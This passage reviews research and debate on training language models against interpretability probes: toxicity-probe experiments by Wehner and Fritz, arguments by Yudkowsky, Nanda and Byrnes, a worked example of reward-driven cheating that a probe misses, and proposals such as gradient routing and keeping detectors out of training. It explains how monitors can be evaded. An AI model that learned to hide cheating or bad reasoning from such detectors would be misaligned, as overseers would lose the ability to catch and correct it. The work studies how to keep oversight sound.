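The differentiable version trained the model to predict toxic internet comments and added a frozen probe's reading to the loss. The aim was to let a model learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone. In the other version, the original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the probe's readings were used to select the least and most toxic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the least toxic response more likely relative to the most toxic. DPO's loss is also differentiable, but no gradient passes through the probe, which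 is used only to choose the pairs.

The table gives the number of toxic responses to 100 test prompts and the AUC of three kinds of probe after training. The held-out probes were fitted before training but were not used in it, and the retrained probes were fitted afterwards.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, no probe | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
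| Toxic comments, loss through one probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Differentiating through the probe prevented only three toxic responses in 100, and the probe used in training became somewhat less accurate. A new probe was as accurate as the original had been, so the information was still in the activations, in slightly different directions. Wehner and Fritz think that training mainly lowered all the original probe's readings without changing their order much. If so, a lower threshold would restore most of its accuracy.

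More surprisingly, in the DPO experiments, choosing pairs with a probe left all the probes accurate, while choosing them with a text classifier, which doesn't use activations, made the other probes less accurate. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer responses based on a probe's scores encourages it to keep the features that the probe reads. Another possible explanation is that the original model wrote all the responses before training began, so the policy could not discover new responses that the probe scored wrongly and learn to repeat them.

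Wehner and Fritz ran each setting only once, and they studied toxicity, which is visible in the text. They also could not tell whether the model had stopped producing toxic content internally or had only stopped writing it.

### Whether training on a detector destroys it

Many AI safety researchers oppose this kind of training altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique", because developers would lose the tools they need to find out when a model is misbehaving.

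Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers the question empirical. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026), he points out that all training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and sees no basic reason to allow outputs as proxies but forbid activations. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons rather than because someone is watching, may be easier to specify with activations. Nanda is less worried when no gradient passes through the probe, though he says nobody knows how much harder this makes a probe to break.

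He also argues that gradient descent usually takes the easiest path. If a model can do well at its task only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust. But if the model can also do well in an acceptable way, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the acceptable way is to learn.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post from March 2026, argues that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours the policy already samples. If a probe used as the reward is accurate, nearly all the answers it passes are honest, so the update mostly reinforces honesty. When a loss is backpropagated through the probe, training can reduce it much more easily by rotating one direction in the activations than by making the model honest.

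An invented example shows how far the argument about rewards goes. Suppose a grader gives 1 to cheating and an average of 0.6 to honest attempts, and the trainer subtracts 1 whenever a probe flags cheating. The probe misses 1% of it:

| | Honest | Flagged cheating | Unflagged cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward after the penalty | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability at the start | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Average push on the logit | +0.148 | −0.151 | +0.003 |
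| Probability later | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Average push on the logit | −0.004 | 0 | +0.004 |

At first, the push towards honesty is over 40 times as strong as the push towards undetected cheating. Once the flagged cheating has gone, training slowly replaces honesty with cheating that the probe misses. If honest attempts earned the same reward of 1 as undetected cheating, this replacement would not be favoured, which is Nanda's point about having an acceptable way to succeed. An accurate probe therefore helps most when the task is not too hard to do honestly, and it may need to stop influencing the reward before the rare cheating it misses becomes dominant.

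A commenter on Nanda's post expected reinforcement to be worse than backpropagation through the probe, because the effect of reinforcement may generalise to other probes. A gradient through one probe targets that probe's direction w. The ten toxicity probes of Wehner and Fritz had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, so shifting the activations by 6 units against one probe would move another probe's weighted sum by only about 1.5. Reward doesn't target one probe's direction and may reinforce a broad change that lowers the readings of many probes. The classifier-based DPO run weakened probes that it never used, which is consistent with the commenter's expectation, but the probe-based runs are not.

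Another comment in the thread gave a reason to worry less about training against probes. A reward model is a language model with a final linear layer, so it resembles a probe on the last layer, and developers have trained against reward models for years without obvious harm to interpretability. As in RLFR, however, these probes usually read a model separate from the one being trained.

### Keeping the reward away from what the probe reads

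Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about ordinary language models but thinks a different design could avoid the problem. His example in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) is human compassion. People feel bad when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside its learned model of the world. Yet people do not generally stop believing bad news to avoid the feeling.

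Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs, which change when predictions fail, from desires, which change with reward. The reward system reads the beliefs but directly updates only the desires, so it creates no gradient towards beliefs that it can't detect. In a language model, the same weights encode both, and a reward based on a probe can change the activations that the probe reads.

In a footnote added on February 13, 2026, Byrnes conceded that the design still allows selection among samples. The belief system may already contain two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that does not. If the second occurs by chance, reward will make it more common. A partly evasive plan could also earn some reward and lead step by step to a fully evasive one. Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed, because reward cannot directly create an evasive plan that the belief system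 does not contain.

Commenters suggested building this separation into a language model with gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. Gradient routing masks parts of the gradient so that chosen data update only chosen parameters. If θ(B) stands for the parameters that hold beliefs and θ(D) for those that hold desires, the contribution of the probe to the update would be

change in θ(D) = −η λ s × gradient of log p(y) with respect to θ(D)

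change in θ(B) = 0

For this to protect the probe, the activations it reads must depend only on θ(B) and the text. Gradient routing would then protect the probe as a frozen copy does, while letting it read the policy's own beliefs as they develop. It is an open question whether anyone can find or create such parameters without making the model less capable. Developers might have to impose the division from the start of training, and training on the reward might still produce a less direct way around the probe. The forum post that defends rewards from probes ranks this separation as the safest design, followed by a frozen copy, a reward from the policy's own activations and, last, backpropagation through the probe, but describes the separation as likely to be hard to achieve in language models.

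### Detectors kept out of training

Another commenter on Nanda's post argued that developers need a detector that training has not touched. Developers who train on behaviour can check the reasoning, and if they also train on the reasoning, they can check the activations. Once they train on the activations too, they have nothing further upstream to check. If the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to hide the signs. The commenter also warned that a company that finds a useful technique will tend to assume the technique is safe until someone proves otherwise, even without an independent detector to check it.

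Nanda replied that researchers can build many kinds of detector from activations. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may still work, and a probe for one concept may still work after training against a probe for another. He also doubts that today's interpretability tools are good enough to serve as a final test, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts. If a technique does teach models to hide bad behaviour, he expects outside researchers could easily show this.

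Some experiments already evaluate the model with a measure that was not used in training. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a linear probe in training to detect whether a hint in the question influenced the model's answer, then checks the improvement with a separate behavioural measure. A behavioural check is more independent than a second probe fitted to the same labels.

Fitting a new probe after training is another safeguard, and it worked in most of Wehner and Fritz's runs. Refitting the probe repeatedly during training is riskier. Nanda expects that a new probe will usually still work on a model trained against a frozen probe, but that replacing the probe every 100 steps would eventually remove every representation that such a probe could read. Keeping the probe up to date improves the training signal and, for the same reason, leaves less for a later monitor to find.

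*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a forum post, proposes a compromise in which developers train on interpretability only as the last step. They would do no capability training during or after it, so that the model has less opportunity to relearn bad behaviour in a form the tools miss. They would evaluate the safety of the version from before that step and trust the final model no more than that version. This keeps the detectors intact for the evaluation, but the evaluation cannot reveal problems that the last step introduces.
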